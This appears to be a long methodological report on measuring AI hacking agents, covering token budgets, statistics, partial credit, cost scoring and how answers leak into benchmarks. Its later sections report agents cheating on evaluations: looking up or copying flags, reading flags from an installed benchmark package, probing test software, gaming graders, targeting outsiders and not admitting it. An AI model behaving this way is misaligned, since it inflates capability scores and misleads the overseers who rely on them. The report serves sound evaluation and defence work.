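Some failures had little to do with either model. In one InterCode-CTF task, both agents failed all ten attempts because the test machine could not find the address of a file they had to download, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

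To estimate how common such problems were, the team searched the InterCode-CTF transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures are rough, because an agent that writes a very slow program also produces a timeout. Both models used the same machines, so the threefold difference must partly reflect how they behaved. Seah and colleagues think a more capable model could have found a way round many of the faults, so the scores may be too low.

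They suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly fail for this reason. A team that excludes these tasks has to do so for every model, including those that found a way around the problem. Otherwise the models are scored on different sets of tasks, each missing the ones that gave that model trouble.

### A budget that is fair to one generation

A budget of 2.5 million tokens was plenty for the two models in the exercise, but not for later ones. AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on private tasks and found that the recent ones could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

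In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens adds four points, the next four points require another 5 million tokens, and the four after that require another 10 million. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the newest models scored still higher on single challenges when given more than 100 million tokens. UK AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on the institute's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million.

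The token budget can change the measured rate of progress as well as individual scores. AISI estimated how long a task the best models could complete with 80% reliability: about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. A team that keeps its budget fixed for consistency will therefore understate how fast models are improving.

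Part of the gain may come from the harness. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run soon exceeds it. AISI gave its agents a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier history so that the run can continue. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the effect of this design from that of the models, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness. A larger token budget also does not help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds.

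AISI reports the success rate at each token budget as a curve, and keeps raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. If a team recorded when each success came, it can also compare its 100-million-token results with an older score from a 2.5-million-token budget by counting only the successes within the first 2.5 million tokens. This comparison is fair only if the harness was otherwise the same and the agents didn't know their budget, since an agent that knows its budget may pace itself.

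### Repeated attempts

A team that repeats each task can report either the average success rate or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. One team could correctly report 30% and another 83% for the same model on the same task.

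The formula applies to one task at a time. A benchmark might have two tasks, one that a model solves in 60% of its attempts and one that it never solves. The model's pass@5 is 99% on the first task and 0 on the second, which averages to just under 50%. Putting its average success rate of 30% into the formula would instead give 83%. Readers therefore cannot calculate pass@k from a published average without the results for each task.

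In the joint exercise, repeated attempts at the same task often had different results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode-CTF tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39. Pass@10 would count all of these tasks as solved, which makes it a sensible measure for an attacker who can easily keep trying but a poor one if the first failure raises an alarm.

An attempt can also include several answers. Kassianik and colleagues let an agent submit up to three answers before they counted the attempt as a failure. An agent that first submits a dummy flag can therefore try again, whereas it would fail if only one answer were allowed.

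#### How much of a gap is chance?

If one model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, the difference could be due to chance. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for the first model and 31% to 83% for the second. These intervals overlap, so both models could have a true success rate of, say, 45%. If both did, their results would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

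With 30 and 60 successes in 100 attempts each, the intervals shrink to about 22–40% and 50–69%, and chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. Overlap is only a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores.

More attempts at the same tasks help only up to a point, because a benchmark's score also depends on which tasks its designers chose. For example, a model might average 57% on a benchmark of 79 tasks, with a true success rate that varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. As an estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks, that average has a standard error of 5.6 points with one attempt per task, 4.3 with five and 4.1 with ten. Going from five attempts to ten doubles the cost but reduces the error by only 0.2 points.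 This is probably one reason why the uncertainty in the joint exercise levelled off after five attempts. Beyond that, the money is better spent on more tasks.

Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than these figures suggest, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Kassianik and colleagues use this when they compare the same runs with different spending limits. They draw many random samples from the list of tasks, recalculate the gain each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. When the limit on Cybench rose from $0.80 to $2.10, that range was 10 to 29 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0 to 6 for GPT-5.5, which may not have improved at all.

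NIST AI 800-3, a separate report on such methods, recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability, much as the institutes' analysis did. NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. All three benchmarks it used consist of general questions, so there is still little evidence that the approach works for hacking agents.

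### Credit for unfinished attacks

Cybench's subtasks give partial credit, but they also give the agent hints. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark that gives partial credit without hints by checking the agent's transcript for progress afterwards. DeepRed has ten target machines from a public training site. For each one, the team used a published solution to list milestones, such as recovering a password, getting a first foothold and taking over the administrator's account. An agent's score is the share of milestones it reaches.

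In early trials, no agent took over any of the ten machines, so counting only complete solutions would have given every model a zero. With credit for milestones, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 35% and the weakest of ten models scored 5%. The team capped runs at 60 steps and left out expensive models, so these scores are weak evidence of the best that models can do.

Even with practice, a person needs up to an hour to mark one transcript. The team therefore had one language model summarise each transcript and a second decide which milestones the summary showed. To check this method, four people marked 60 transcripts, with two people marking each one. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human markers reached 0.78 with one another, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans.

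Other pairs did much worse. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement fell below zero with all four judge models, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence. Two teams that use the same milestones but different summarisers could report quite different scores for the same run. Because the summariser and judge both affect the score, they have to be the same for every model tested.

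Milestones also assume a particular route of attack. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose machines with a single known route, and they note that a machine with several would need a separate list of milestones for each. Nobody could write such a list in advance for a target like Zero Energy, which has no planted way in. The average score also doesn't show how the points are spread across machines. A model that finishes a third of the machines can have the same score as one that gets a third of the way into every machine, although only the first has completed an attack.

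### Scores that count the cost

Giving models equal token budgets does not always make a comparison fair, because models differ in price per token and in how many tokens they need to say the same thing. Kassianik and colleagues instead limit the money spent on each attempt and report the success rate and the cost per solved task. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of their Cybench tasks at $1.16 per solved task, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% at $3.18. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1%, about as many as Opus did with $2.10.

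The cost per success can also help a tester choose a budget. AISI and Irregular calculate it by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is what an economical attacker would spend. A well-funded state might spend far more, so a test of the most a model can do needs a larger budget.

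Refusals can make these figures very misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the results table, $0.42, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and refusals cost almost nothing. Its success rate was 9.4%. The same model scored 87.2% in a later run, after the team's account had passed an identity check at OpenAI. Kassianik and colleagues do not claim that the check caused the change, since the date and OpenAI's systems may also have differed, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower after the check than before. A reader who saw only the first score would have thought Sol was one of the weakest models in the study.

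Scores also depend on how technical failures are counted. Six of MiniMax M3's attempts ended because the connection to the model failed, and the team counted them as unsolved, which lowered the score by about four percentage points. Counting them this way is reasonable for a buyer who wants a service that works, but not for someone who wants to know how well the model can hack.

Costs in dollars also go out of date. If a company halves its prices, the same spending limit buys twice as many tokens, and the score may rise even though the model has not changed. A report that gives the number of tokens as well as the price lets readers redo the calculation.

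### Tuning on the test

A tester who wants a model's best performance has to try different prompts and settings. If the tester does this on the tasks that produce the final score, the chosen prompts and settings may work better on those tasks than on others. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

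NAAIMES's guidance to keep 20–30% of tasks for the final score is hard to follow with existing hacking benchmarks. On Cybench, that is 8 to 12 tasks, so a single task would change the final score by 8 to 12.5 percentage points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Evaluators could instead tune the agent on another benchmark, such as NYU CTF Bench, and keep all of Cybench for the final score. The effort spent on tuning also has to be equal. If a company spends a month improving the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the comparison is unfair even though each model has its own prompt.

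### What a report has to state

Official guidance on this is new and voluntary. NIST's January 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on how reliable agents are. NAAIMES based its July 2026 guidance on NIST's.

NAAIMES asks testers to record the model version, the provider, the settings, the state of the safeguards and the exact version of the code. The problems described above add a few items. For a hacking test, another team would need at least the following:

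| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company that serves it, the type of account and the dates of the runs |
| Safeguards | On or off, any attempts to get round them, and the number of refusals |
| Tasks | Version of the benchmark, any repairs, and every excluded task with the reason |
| Agent | Harness and version, full prompt, tools, internet access, and how it condenses its history |
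| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and any other limits on the choice of tokens |
| Limits | Tokens, steps, time or money per attempt, and how often attempts reached the limit |
| Marking | What counts as a success, how many answers an agent may submit, and how refusals and technical failures count |
| Statistics | Attempts per task, average or pass@k, results for each task, and an interval with its method |

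The provider also has to be the same, because an open model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. One company may allow less text in the context window or store the model's numbers with less precision to save money. NAAIMES advises testers to run a small trial first, compare the results with published ones and investigate any large discrepancy.

Seah and colleagues give most of these details but withhold the names of the two models, so other teams can repeat their procedure but cannot check their scores. NAAIMES also recommends keeping the full logs of every run, which would settle many disputes about what an agent did. However, a team that publishes the logs of a successful attack also publishes the solution.

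## How do answers leak, and how far do leaks raise scores?

Solutions to hacking tasks are easy to find. After a contest, players and organisers post write-ups that explain how to solve a challenge and often include the flag. In some tasks, the designer also left the flag somewhere an agent can read it without an attack.

### Three ways to get a flag without earning it

Contamination, or leakage through training data, has several causes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists benchmark files collected along with the rest of the web, write-ups and teaching materials, practice questions in later training, and test items that developers deliberately include to raise their ranking. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which altered or partly hidden test examples raised scores almost as much as exact copies.

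A model trained on a write-up of the bakery task might remember the flag, or only that the password is in an old settings file. Remembering only the location is harder to detect, because the agent still opens the file and logs in. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated security testing, describes a more obvious case, in which models write out their commands and the target's imagined replies in one go, then produce a memorised flag without contacting the target.

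Solution lookup happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark published after the model was trained. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for NIST, calls this "solution contamination", so readers have to check which kind of contamination a paper means.

Flawed tasks can expose the flag with no outside help. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag accidentally included in a configuration file. A flawed grader can also raise scores. On CVE-Bench, the grader gave several models credit for overwhelming the target server with data until it stopped responding, although they had not used the intended vulnerability. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post by the benchmark's developers on the ddkang blog, reports that two fixes lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

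Each kind of leak needs its own remedy. Testers can prevent contamination by using tasks that no model has trained on, and they can prevent lookup by blocking access to published solutions. Neither step helps if the flag is in a folder the model can open, and someone has to find and fix that mistake. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) similarly classifies leaks by the remedy that each one defeats.

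### Old contests and live contests

Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tried to avoid published answers. Their system, CTFusion, enters agents in contests that are still running, before anyone has posted a solution.

A contest site treats each account as a team, so six agents with six accounts would distort the ranking. If they shared an account, each would see which challenges the others had solved. CTFusion therefore places a proxy program between the agents and the site. The proxy shows each agent only its own progress and forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the site. When another agent submits an answer to the same challenge, the proxy checks it without contacting the site.

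The team entered five contests in July and August 2025 with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model ran in two agent systems, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. On average, the six combinations solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the 180 usable tasks in NYU CTF Bench.

The dates are consistent with contamination. The newest New York tasks are from 2023, and GPT-4.1's and Claude's knowledge runs to June 2024 and April 2024 respectively, their developers say. Both models could have trained on the old solutions but not on those from the summer of 2025.

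However, the live challenges may have been harder. To compare difficulty, Lee and colleagues use the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives to each event. The average was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the New York ones, which the team calls broadly comparable. These weights depend on participation, results and a community vote, so they are a poor guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. If they do reflect difficulty, the live contests were somewhat harder, which would lower the live scores.

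The choice of live contests affects the size of the 8-point gap. In SekaiCTF, one of the two live contests with high weights, five of the six combinations got no rank, apparently because they solved nothing. The published percentages imply about 176 live challenges in total, 37 of them from SekaiCTF. If the sixth combination solved only one of those 37, the average on the other four contests was about 7.8%, and SekaiCTF accounts for about 1.5 points of the gap.

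Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. They argue that any contamination did not change the models' order, since GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini second and Claude third on both sets. But that order did not hold with D-CIPHER on the live contests, where Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and Claude, which tied.

### Adding web search

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench again. Across three models and 180 tasks, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540.

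The logs contain 71 attempts that the team counts as cheating because the agent relied on an existing solution. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag, and in the other eight it used a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the one it needed.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with live contests, because the tasks were the same and the logs show where answers came from. Looking up answers could explain the whole gain. If each of the 71 attempts produced a separate solve, removing them would leave 59 solves, or 10.9%, slightly below the score without search. But the paper counts attempts rather than solves, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so the exact share of the gain due to lookup is unknown.

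The experiment also doesn't show how often agents would look for answers unprompted, because the instructions required every plan to start with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that human contestants routinely search for techniques and similar cases. In one task, for example, the agent found general guides to attacking programs and then worked out the attack itself. The version without search also solved that task.

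### Telling a model not to use what it knows

The third experiment tried to measure contamination without web search. Lee and colleagues changed D-CIPHER's prompt to instruct the agent to rely only on its own reasoning and not "use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%). They conclude that much of D-CIPHER's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

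That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. All of a model's knowledge of encryption and programming is pre-trained, so a model that follows the instruction might avoid a standard technique that any contestant would use. The instruction also may not stop a model from recalling a solution, since the model may be unable to tell where an idea came from. The drop could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of contamination.

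The drop could also be chance. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But both versions of the agent attempted the same tasks, so the samples are not independent, and only the results for each task could show whether chance is a likely explanation. It would be unlikely if the agent given the instruction failed 14 tasks that the other version solved and solved no new ones, but quite plausible if it failed 40 and solved 26 new ones.

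All three models are old, so these percentages can't be applied to current ones. A model that can solve nearly every task without leaked answers has little to gain from them, but it may also be better at finding them.

### How often do newer models look for answers?

CAISI searched its past test logs for cheating, which it defines broadly to include looking up answers and tricking the grader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On Cybench, CAISI found three such solutions by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. The models often tried to guess flags, but no guess was correct.

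Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined sometimes broke the rules of the hacking tasks or went outside their scope. Common methods included searching for solutions online and probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

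Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Every Model Cheats* that agents cheat routinely and that this raises pass rates far beyond the models' real ability. Earlier audits of Cybench, by contrast, found cheating in only 0.3–3.4% of runs. The team ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks, using three prompts that differed in how strongly they discouraged cheating, and audited all 1,518 runs.

These studies may be consistent with each other, because most of the models in CAISI's logs were older and weaker, and the studies count different things. A single cheating rate for "AI models" would therefore mean little unless it was reported with the prompt, the internet access and the definition of cheating used.

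### Tracing where the flag came from

Looking for known forms of cheating can miss other ways of getting a flag without an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how agents obtained every flag. The team ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. The 1,435 attempts yielded 1,056 flags after the team excluded 47 unusable runs.

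The CTF-ABACUS system first puts the agent's actions and the replies it received in chronological order. It labels each step with a phase of the attack, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness, and with the technique used. It then looks for the first step that actually exploits the target and the first place where the flag appears.

In the bakery example, the agent logs in with the stolen password and sees the flag in the staff notes. CTF-ABACUS counts the solve as genuine because the exploit comes before the flag and the flag comes from the target. If the flag had been in a file the agent could simply open, CTF-ABACUS would record a flag without a demonstrated exploit. It also has categories for flags that come from an outside source and for those that first appear in the agent's reasoning.

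#### Checking the judges

Deciding which step exploits the target takes judgement, which Milner and colleagues leave to two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two judge separately so that any favouritism towards models from their own families can be detected. The main results use Claude's verdicts.

An automated audit of these verdicts scored how well they fitted the evidence, with an average of 98.3 out of 100. Security researchers also judged 92 cases without seeing the system's verdicts, which is a more convincing check because language models may share the same mistakes. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated exploit. If the same error rates applied to all the flags, the share backed by an attack would fall from 73% to about 70%, so these errors probably don't change the overall finding.

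People made the final decision on how the agent got each of the 127 flags that first appeared in its reasoning. They concluded that it had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. Of the other three, one leaked from the material supplied for the run, one was a lucky guess and one was unclear.

#### What the shortfall consists of

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
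| Demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked during the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The paper reports 17 cases of recall and lookup combined. Subtracting the nine recalled flags leaves eight lookups. Depending on the benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the flags were backed by a demonstrated exploit. Most of the remaining flags have not been shown to come from memorisation. Exposed flags were almost nine times as common as recall and lookup combined.

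The count of nine recalled flags probably understates contamination, however. An agent that remembers a write-up's method and carries out each step against the target looks exactly like one that worked out the attack itself, and CTF-ABACUS counts both as genuine. It can show that the agent performed the attack, but not that the agent could have done so on an unfamiliar task.

The count of 151 exposed flags may overstate the number of flawed tasks. Some beginner challenges are meant to be solved by searching through files, so an honest solution can look like a shortcut. Milner and colleagues acknowledge this problem for trivial tasks. Their judges also worked without the official solutions, which might have shown what the designers intended.

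Models don't always take a shortcut when a task has an exposed flag. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% were solved through a mixture of demonstrated attacks and other routes. All six models got an exposed flag in only five challenges, so deleting such challenges would remove only a small part of the problem.

Broken targets also contribute to inflated scores. In the two runs the paper describes in detail, the agent tried and failed to reach the files or server it needed, then recalled the flag in one run and looked up the answer in the other. An agent can score 1 on such a task only by remembering or finding the answer, so an honest agent scores 0. Repairing the connection would let the agent attempt the real attack and make the score more accurate, even if no one found the leaked solution.

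#### Correcting the scores

Every model's score falls if only demonstrated attacks count. Milner and colleagues give the reduction as 17.4–22.6%, which must mean percentage points, because 27.1% of all recovered flags lack a demonstrated attack and the models' relative losses therefore can't all be below 23%. Part of the reduction is due to the strict standard of evidence, which also excludes the 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning, even though people confirmed them.

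The correction also changes the ranking. The correlation between the old and new orders is 0.60 over all four benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With six models, a few changes of place can lower the correlation that much. The reductions differ by at most 5.2 points, so two models can swap places only if their original scores were that close. The correction varies far more between benchmarks than between models. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but there is little evidence here that one model gained much more than the others from shortcuts.

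Cybench shows how large the correction can be. The median model recovered flags in 36% of its runs, and the median share of those flags that were genuine was 62%. Multiplying the two gives

0.36 × 0.62 ≈ 0.22,

or a corrected score of about 22%. This is only a rough figure, because the two medians may belong to different models. It also describes models that did badly to begin with. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, with less money per attempt, so the harness or broken targets probably held the models back here. The 62% should not be used to correct Cybench scores from other teams.

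### What the remedies cost

Most remedies work against only some kinds of leak:

| Remedy | Contamination | Solution lookup | Exposed flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Yes, while the tasks stay private | Yes, while the solutions stay private | No |
| Marker string | Partly | No | No |
| Rewritten variant | Partly | Partly | No |
| Live contest | Yes | Yes, until solutions appear | No |
| Blocked internet | No | Yes, if nothing is left open | No |
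| Trace review | Rarely | Usually | Usually |

#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests give the broadest protection against published answers, but they are expensive to build. To make *CyScenarioBench*, the company Irregular studies real attacks, works out what choices the attackers had and builds new environments around similar choices. It uses no published challenges and keeps the scenarios private, so it also has to find any exposed flags or broken targets itself.

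#### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a distinctive piece of text that a benchmark's authors put in every published file. AI companies can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on every company filtering its data. It also misses write-ups by contestants, who have no reason to include the marker. Benchmark authors may as well add one, but it doesn't show that a model is free of contamination.

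Authors can also encrypt the solutions or share them only on request, which makes them harder to collect automatically. But other researchers then have to ask for the files before they can check that a task works.

#### Rewritten variants

DyCodeEval, a programming benchmark that *Reward Modeling* also describes, uses several AI agents to change a problem's setting while keeping its logic. A tester could turn the bakery into a library, move the password to another file and choose a new flag, so that an agent that remembered the old flag would fail.

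Changing only a challenge's flag takes the least work. In Lee and colleagues' web search experiment, it would have made all 63 copied flags wrong, though an agent that had found a write-up could still have followed its method. Some flags are hidden inside encrypted files or compiled programs, which the tester would have to rebuild. Larger changes give more protection, but they may make the task easier or harder, so someone has to solve each variant and compare its difficulty with the original's. Light rewriting is a weak defence against contamination, because even altered copies of test examples can raise scores.

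#### Live contests

Live contests supply new tasks that testers don't have to write, and let them compare agents with people under the same conditions. At CubeCTF, for example, where 375 teams solved at least one challenge, the best of the six combinations in CTFusion ranked 90th. CTFusion works with contests hosted on CTFd, a platform used by at least 45 of the 192 online contests listed between January and August 2025.

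The main drawback of live contests is that their scores are hard to compare. A contest usually lasts only a couple of days, so testers can't run enough attempts to get precise scores, and a model released the following month never faces the same test under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues recommend prioritizing live tests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence. That makes sense for checking whether a high score carries over to new tasks, but fixed tasks are better for measuring progress from one model to the next.

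#### Blocked internet access

Cutting off the internet is an easy way to stop agents from looking up answers, and it protects outsiders, whom agents had targeted during an AISI test in July 2026. But it can also make an agent look less capable than it is. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents most often used the internet to install software. They also consulted manuals and a public database of factored numbers, which can help with encryption puzzles. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites.

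Such a list needs careful checking. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes a test that blocked most of the internet but left open a code-hosting site, where Kimi K3, a Chinese model, found the solution. Testers should assume that a capable agent will try every connection they leave open.

Instructions can discourage models from looking up answers without blocking useful sites, but testers have to say exactly what they forbid. CAISI's earlier Cybench instructions did not tell models not to look up flags. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too broad. They banned seeking any additional information about a flaw, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. Models may also end tasks early when warned against cheating. Under the standard anti-cheating prompt in *Every Model Cheats*, Grok 4.20 ended 18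 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and the team excluded those results. The paper's method section does not establish that the warning caused the early endings.

#### Trace review

Reading the transcript of each run can reveal whether a model looked up the answer or found an exposed flag, but it takes a lot of skilled work. CAISI therefore uses three language models as reviewers, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer receives the transcript, the task's score, the intended solution and a list of known cheating methods with examples. It rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case when the average rating is at least 5. People then check the successful cases. CAISI found that reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution, especially on CTF challenges, where a flag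 can be in many legitimate places.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) also uses the published solution in its review. It compares the agent's findings with each stage of the known attack and marks the stage as covered, partly covered or not covered. This gives more information than checking only for the flag, but an agent that finds a valid new route may appear to have missed stages it didn't need.

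Simpler checks don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported flags from keywords in the command that first revealed them, but the same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another. The detector raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart.

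Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute either. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It warns that checking runs delays results, and that pressure to publish quickly may leave too little time for it. A tester with limited time can start with the successful runs, since a leaked answer could have raised the score only in those.

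## How quickly do models outgrow the tests?

In 2024, the best model that Zhang and colleagues tested on Cybench solved 17.5% of the tasks. Less than two years later, by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved them all.

A test is saturated once several models succeed in every attempt, because their success rates can no longer be used to rank them. A model may solve a test for the first time before that point. If the best model takes over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, a better model can still score higher.

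### AISI's private challenges

AISI's own single challenges lasted a little longer. According to The Decoder, all the leading models have fully solved those at the basic difficulty level since at least February 2026. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error.

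AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% in the later test. All four of the later figures are whole multiples of 1/105, which is what five attempts at each of 21 tasks would produce. If AISI ran the test that way, 68.6% is 72 successes and 73% would be 77, and a second set of runs could easily differ by five successes through chance. A change to the task list or the token budget could also explain the difference.

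### How AISI estimates a time horizon

Success rates on a fixed set of tasks are a poor measure of progress over several years because they can't rise above 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how the institute calculates one from a set of tasks it calls its narrow cyber suite.

AISI first gives each task a length, the time a security expert would need for it. Experts did more than a third of the tasks while being timed, and AISI uses expert estimates for the others. Each model then attempts the tasks with a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task. From the success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the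 time horizons of the most capable models at each date, which gives the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

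The curve is based on few models, but when AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Errors in the task lengths are harder to check. If the experts overestimated every length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the experts had misjudged the long tasks more than the short ones, which is a real possibility because the long tasks have the fewest timed runs.

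Other groups have found similar rates. METR, a non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks. AISI calculates from METR's results that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given 2 million tokens, had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take experts about three hours.

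This agreement is reassuring about the general pace, but all three groups measure difficulty by how long a task takes people. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. If companies are improving their models fastest on the kinds of work that take people longest, all three estimates will overstate how far the skill extends.

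### Why saturation makes the horizon impossible to estimate

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

To see why this is a problem, suppose that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task, t, along a simple S-shaped curve:

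P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply its success rate falls around that point. Testers can estimate both numbers if the model succeeds on most short tasks and fails on many long ones.

Now suppose the model solves 99.9% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks. A curve with h = 24 hours and b = 10 fits this result, since (12/24)^10 is about 0.001. A curve with h = 12,000 hours and b = 1 fits it equally well, since 12/12,000 is also 0.001. The model's 80% horizon is about 21 hours on the first curve and 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, on the second. Testing the model on tasks of 12 hours or less could not show which curve is right, because on both curves it almost never fails them.

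The horizon therefore depends on the failures, and models rarely fail tasks in a saturated suite. AISI reports very wide upper margins of error for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also says that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated.

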